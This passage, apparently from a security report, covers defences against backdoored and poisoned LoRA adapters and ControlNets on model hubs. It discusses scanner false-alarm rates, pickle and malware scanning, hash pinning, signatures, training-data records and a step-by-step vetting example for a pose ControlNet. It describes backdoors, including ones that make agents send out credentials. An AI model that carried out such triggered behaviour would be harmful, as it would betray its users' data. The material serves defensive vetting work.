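A poisoned file that passes the first scan never reaches the better test. On the larger Qwen model, the best weight statistic missed 10 of the 19 poisoned adapters, so a hub that used it as the first stage would miss those 10 however good the second stage was. The hub could lower the threshold to send more files to the second stage, but that would reduce the saving from scanning in two stages.

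It is also optimistic to assume that the two tests are independent, because a clean adapter with unusual training data might have odd weights and give odd answers, causing both tests to flag it. If the behavioural test flagged 20% of the clean repositories that had failed the weight scan, 6,540 false alarms would remain instead of 327.

In *Hidden in the Weights* (November 2026), the security company CrowdStrike reports that its researchers developed a "two-stage approach" to detect backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is a vendor's claim about its own work. To judge it, a buyer would need the false-alarm rate of each stage on adapters that CrowdStrike did not train, and the share of poisoned adapters that the first stage misses.

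A scanner's alarms are much more reliable when there is already reason to suspect the modules it scans. Suppose that, among adapters that copy popular releases and come from new accounts, one in twenty is poisoned. The same scanner, with perfect detection and a 1% false alarm rate, would be right in about 84% of its alarms for this group, whereas nearly all its alarms across the whole hub were false.

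## Vetting practices for hubs and users

No detector can yet show by itself that a download is safe, so hubs and users have to combine checks on the file, its origin and its behaviour. The easiest checks to run mostly protect against threats other than a backdoor in the weights.

### What Hugging Face and Civitai scan

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository for malware each time the owner commits a change, so scanning takes no effort from users. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors to the repository see a warning. A new file may have no result for a few minutes, so a missing badge doesn't mean that the file is clean.

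A second scan lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this isn't foolproof, because staff maintain the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Cisco, which develops the hub's antivirus program, ClamAV, has since added detection of malicious code in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. The page's statement that ClamAV can't catch pickle exploits is therefore out of date.

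Hugging Face also displays scan results from partner companies. Code in a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes a scanner that follows the execution paths in pickle files. VirusTotal (2025) added its results to the hub's file pages in October 2025.

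These scanners can give different results. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a file that Hugging Face marks as dangerous may pass JFrog's commercial scanner, and the reverse also happens. The scanners can also all miss a malicious file. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the company uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face and no scanner flagged it. Trail of Bits was introducing a competing scanner, and the test came before VirusTotal joined, but users should still not rely on a "safe" label when deciding whether to load a pickle file.

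Civitai stores a pickle scan result and a virus scan result for each file. Civitai's *Model versions* lists both, along with several hashes, among the data that other programs can request. The virus scan appears to use ClamAV as well, since Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a step that runs ClamAV on model files.

Neither hub's documentation describes a scan for backdoors in the weights. JFrog lists nine file types that it checks for malicious code, and safetensors, which can't hold code, is not among them.

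Hugging Face warns users about unsafe files but may still allow the download. A small hub, at least, can be stricter. Arc en Ciel's *Model Safety & Download Verification*, updated in October 2026, describes a site that blocks every download until the file has passed its checks. The site lists 16,064 downloadable files, of which 15,976 are in safetensors format and none can contain pickle. These figures are self-reported, and Hugging Face has about 200 times as many repositories, but they suggest that a hub for image models can refuse pickle files and still offer most of what its users want. The site's "CLEAN" label covers only malware, file structure and hashes, so a well-formed file with a backdoor in its weights would also receive it.

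### Safe formats and isolation

A user who accepts only safetensors files avoids code inside the weights, but the program that loads the files may still have flaws, as the diffusers library did. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. Users should keep both libraries up to date and download only the files they need, which for most add-on modules are the weights and a short settings file.

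Isolation limits the damage if a flaw remains. The user runs the module in a container or on a separate machine that holds no passwords and can't connect to the internet, so malicious code that gets past the scanner has little to steal and no way to send it out. A company can set this up once and use it for every download, though it has to fetch the backbone and other files in advance. The setup is less convenient for a hobbyist with one computer.

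How much isolation helps against a poisoned module depends on what the module does. An agent that can't reach the internet can't send credentials to an attacker, even if a backdoor makes it try. But many agents need internet access, and their owners can only restrict it to approved addresses. For an image generator, isolation doesn't stop the backdoor from causing harm, because the harmful picture is the output the user takes out of the container.

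### Pinning a file by its hash

To pin a module, the user records the hash, or checksum, of the version they reviewed and has the loading program reject any file with a different hash. This takes almost no effort, but each new version needs a new review.

The Mir2k models that Düzgün found show why pinning matters, because their publisher added the harmful chat templates days after uploading the files. Someone who had pinned an early version would not have received the new template, but they would still have had the trojan on their disk, since pinning only prevents later changes to a file.

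The hash should be a full SHA-256, which has 64 characters. Civitai also lists shorter codes, including AutoV2, which in the site's example is the first ten characters of the SHA-256. Ten characters allow about 1.1 trillion values, enough to make accidental matches unlikely but not to rule out a deliberate one. A user should also pin the settings file and any template, because either can change while the weights stay the same.

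Hashes can also identify files that have lost their descriptions. Civitai lets anyone submit a file's hash and returns the matching page if the site has published that file. Someone who receives an adapter through a chat group can therefore check whether it matches the popular adapter of that name.

### What a signature proves

A hash on a download page doesn't help if an attacker controls the page, because the attacker can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to the publisher's key or account.

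The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program lists all the model's files with their hashes, signs the list with a private key and saves the result as a separate file. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If even one byte of one file has changed, the check fails.

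Publishers can sign files without managing a long-lived key by using Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate for an account they already have. The user then has to specify which account they expect. IBM, for instance, asks people checking one of its models to specify a particular IBM email address as the signer. Without that step, a valid signature means little, because the publisher of a counterfeit can sign it with their own account.

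A signature therefore shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless, because a malicious publisher can validly sign a poisoned adapter. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training.

Hugging Face makes the same distinction about signed uploads, but adds that trusting a file is "pretty safe" if you know and trust the person who signed it. This advice is reasonable for code hidden in a file but too lenient for weights, because an honest author may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

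CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised hub alters a model, but this is true only for users who know that the publisher signs its models and who reject unsigned copies. Otherwise the hub, or an intruder like the one who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, could change the weights and remove the signature. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, so its users know to expect a signature, but most hobbyists' modules have no such history.

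OMS accepts any file format, so an author can sign a LoRA adapter or a ControlNet like any other model, although Maruseac and colleagues do not mention adapters. The adapter needs its own signature because the backbone's signature covers only the backbone's files. Merging two signed adapters produces a new file that neither signature covers. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes such a derived model sign it again, but that person can sign the merged file without knowing whether the original adapters were clean.

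### Records of data and parent models

Vetting a module also involves finding out what went into it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the GitHub user ralphbean distinguishes three documents that can accompany a model: a signature that protects the files, a build record that describes how the author produced them, and a *bill of materials* that lists the ingredients, such as training datasets, parent models and software.

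For a LoRA adapter, a useful bill of materials would name the backbone, the training pictures with their hashes, and any adapters the author merged in, with their weights. A reviewer could then subtract the named adapters and see whether anything remains. If someone later discovers poisoned pictures in a shared dataset, a hub could find every module that lists the dataset and notify the authors. This would especially help unwitting publishers, who have no other way to learn of the problem.

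Two standard bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record a model's ancestry. In a draft posted on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, Sharif points out that neither format cryptographically verifies what it records, and that signing a model's files does not cover where the training data came from. Sharif is proposing a system to fill this gap, but the observation is correct. An author can also sign the bill of materials, but this proves only that the author made the statements in it.

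A malicious publisher can leave the poisoned pictures off the list. CoSAI answers that users who catch a false statement can stop trusting whoever signed it. This works well for companies with a reputation to lose, but poorly on a hub where an attacker can open another account in minutes.

Verma and Patel propose a fuller record, the Model Artifact Trust Standard, which would extend SPDX with evidence from behavioural tests, including tests for triggers. This evidence would be more useful than the publisher's own claims if an independent tester produced and signed it. CoSAI's scheme allows for this, since anyone can attach a signed claim to a model and the user decides whose claims to believe.

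### Rebuilding and comparing

A complete record lets someone else train the module again from the declared data. The user can then replace the download with the rebuilt copy, which leaves out anything the publisher added without declaring it. Chen and colleagues trained a clean LoRA adapter in about five minutes, so this is often practical for small modules. Training a ControlNet on a large collection takes far longer.

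Rebuilt weights rarely match the download byte for byte, because random choices in training and small differences between processors affect the result. A mismatch is therefore not evidence of fraud, and the user has to compare how the two copies behave. Rebuilding also reproduces any poison in the declared data, so anyone rebuilding a ControlNet should check the pairs of images and maps first. They should also use their own training script rather than the publisher's. No study appears to have tested this routine against poisoned modules.

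If the data isn't available, the user can compare the download with a module of known origin that does the same job, giving both the same maps, prompts and starting noise. Two clean modules will still produce different pictures, so the user looks for content that keeps appearing with one module and not the other. This catches a logo that appears in every picture and may catch a backdoor with a common trigger, but not one triggered by a secret phrase.

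The remaining practices apply once someone has decided to use a module. An output filter checks each picture or answer, which adds a little time to every request and catches only harm that the filter can detect. Clean fine-tuning requires trusted data and gave very uneven results on the ControlNets that Lapid and Dubin poisoned, so it makes more sense as an extra precaution than as a way to repair a suspect file.

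### Which practice addresses which threat

In the table below, "yes" means the practice should stop the threat if the user applies it properly, and "partly" means it stops some cases or makes them less likely. The last two columns refer only to backdoors in the weights. Most entries are inferred from how the practices work, because few have been tested in experiments.

| Practice | Code in the file | Loader flaw | Impersonation | File swapped after review | Unwitting publisher | Malicious publisher |
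|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scanning | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Safe format | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pinned hash | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Signature | No | No | Yes, if the real publisher signs | Partly | No | No |
| Data and parent records | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rebuilding from declared data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
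| Comparison with a trusted module | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Isolation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage from code | Limits damage from code | Helps with agents | Helps with agents |
| Output filter | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

A signature only partly protects against a swapped file, because the publisher can swap the file and sign the new version. A pinned hash stops the change no matter who makes it. The entries for rebuilding assume that the user never loads the download. Even then, a malicious publisher can poison the data they declare, so the result depends on how well the user checks that data.

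The first four practices take the least effort and are the easiest to automate, but none of them addresses poisoned weights. A company can use only signed, scanned safetensors files with fixed hashes and still install a backdoor.

### A worked example: a pose ControlNet from an unknown author

Suppose a company is building a system that detects when a warehouse worker has fallen. It has too few photographs of people lying on the floor and wants to generate more. An unknown author has published a ControlNet for body poses, and its preview pictures of fallen people look better than those from the well-known pose ControlNet the company already trusts.

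In the steps below, "tested" means that researchers have studied the method on poisoned modules or confirmed the flaw it addresses. "Inferred" means that the method follows from how the attacks work.

1. The company downloads only the safetensors file and its settings to an isolated machine, using a fixed version of the repository. It records the SHA-256 of both files and installs version 0.38.0 or later of diffusers. (The library update is tested, since it closes the variants that researchers reported. The rest is inferred.)

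2. It looks for a signature and asks the author what the training data was and which ControlNet the training started from. If the author shares the data, the company recomputes each pose map from its image and searches for pictures that occur more than once. A hobbyist may have good reasons not to answer, so silence is not proof of bad intent, but it leaves more work for the later steps. (Inferred.)

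3. It runs both ControlNets on 300 ordinary pose maps from its own photographs, at full conditioning scale and with the same prompts and starting noise. A pose-estimation program measures how well each picture follows its map, and two people look through the pictures for unexpected objects. If the new module is no better than the trusted one, the company stops here and uses the trusted one. If all 300 pictures are clean, the rate of bad pictures from such maps is probably below 1%, though this says nothing about rare triggers. (Inferred.)

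4. It places foreign marks in the maps. With 40 marks, such as brand logos, plain shapes and short pieces of text, in five positions and two sizes, there are 400 marked maps. Three pictures from each, with different starting noise, make 1,200 pictures per module, or 2,400 for both. At three seconds a picture, this takes two hours. (The use of full conditioning scale is tested, on four poisoned edge-map ControlNets whose backdoor was nearly invisible at low settings. The search with foreign marks is inferred.)

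5. It compares how the two modules react. Marks will disturb the trusted module's pictures too, which shows how much disturbance is normal. The company rejects the new module if a mark makes it ignore the pose and produce nearly the same picture from different noise. (Inferred. Yu and colleagues tested a related signal, but not on ControlNets.)

6. In production, it draws every map itself. A pose map contains nothing except the positions of the joints, so the company can extract these coordinates from a photograph and draw a new stick figure on a black background. A logo in the photograph or in a map from outside then never reaches the ControlNet. A trigger could still consist of an unusual pose, but not of a foreign mark. (Inferred.)

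7. It filters the generated pictures before using them. The pose-estimation program discards those that don't match their maps, a duplicate search finds a target that keeps returning, and an NSFW filter removes the obvious cases. People also view batches of pictures side by side to look for a small object that keeps recurring. (Mostly inferred. Jang and colleagues found repeated logos by viewing pictures together, but reported only examples.)

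8. It trains one fall detector on pictures from the new ControlNet and another on pictures from the trusted one, and tests both on real photographs that neither has seen. It releases the first only if it is at least as accurate and its mistakes don't cluster around some object or mark. (Inferred.)

9. It keeps a record that links every generated picture to the hashes of the ControlNet and the backbone. If someone later reports a backdoor in the module, the company can remove the affected pictures and retrain the detector. A new version of the ControlNet starts again at the first step. (Inferred.)

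The fourth step is quite likely to succeed if the trigger is among the 400 marked maps. The lowest success rate in Lapid and Dubin's pose experiments was 74%. At that rate, if the three attempts were independent, at least one of three pictures would show the attacker's target about 98% of the time. But the tester can't know whether the list contains the trigger. Lelle found that inputs similar to the trigger can set off a backdoor in a language-model adapter. If ControlNets behave similarly, a logo of roughly the right shape might be enough, but nobody seems to have measured this.

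The sixth step is probably the most valuable because it doesn't depend on guessing, and it takes less work than the tests. It works only because a pose map is simple enough to redraw from a few coordinates, so a company that used edge maps or depth maps could not do it.

### Rules for hobbyists and small authors

Few hobbyists could meet the standards a company might set for itself. Verma and Patel want hubs to enforce signatures and require complete metadata, including the sources of the training data, for every upload. Someone who trained a watercolour adapter on 30 pictures may have no record of where they came from, or may not have the right to share the pictures. If a hub demanded these records from everyone, many uploaders would invent them, making the records worthless, or move to a site with fewer checks and take users with them.

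The amount of work for authors varies widely by requirement. Converting a file to safetensors takes moments, and many training programs already save in that format. Signing with Sigstore takes one command and a login. Scans and hashes require no work from the author. A hub can reasonably apply these rules to everyone, but it should make signatures optional at first because an unsigned file from a beginner is not suspicious.

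Disclosure of training data, behavioural tests and human review cost much more, so a hub could wait to require them until a module becomes popular. Use is concentrated enough for this to work. On Alibaba's service, 44 adapters account for more than half of all uses. Even at the false-alarm rate of about 11% that Liu and Zhang found on public adapters, scanning those 44 would wrongly flag about five, which a small team could examine by hand. The hub should pay for the tests, because it earns money or attention from popular modules and can spread the cost over many of them.

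Download counts are a poor trigger for review if the hub reacts slowly. The counterfeit OpenAI release topped Hugging Face's trending list within a day, so a hub should review a module before recommending it. An attacker who inflates his download count would then trigger the review sooner. He could instead spread copies over many accounts to keep each one below the review threshold, so the hub would have to add up the downloads of identical and nearly identical files.

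Popularity is also a poor guide to how much harm one use can do. An adapter with only ten downloads may need a full review if it is for a coding agent with access to a company's servers, while a portrait style adapter with a thousand may not. Hubs often can't see how people use a module, but they can ask for more evidence when its author advertises it for agents, medicine or security. They can also put modules that have passed only the basic checks in a clearly marked category, so that hobbyists can keep publishing and companies know which tests they still have to run themselves.
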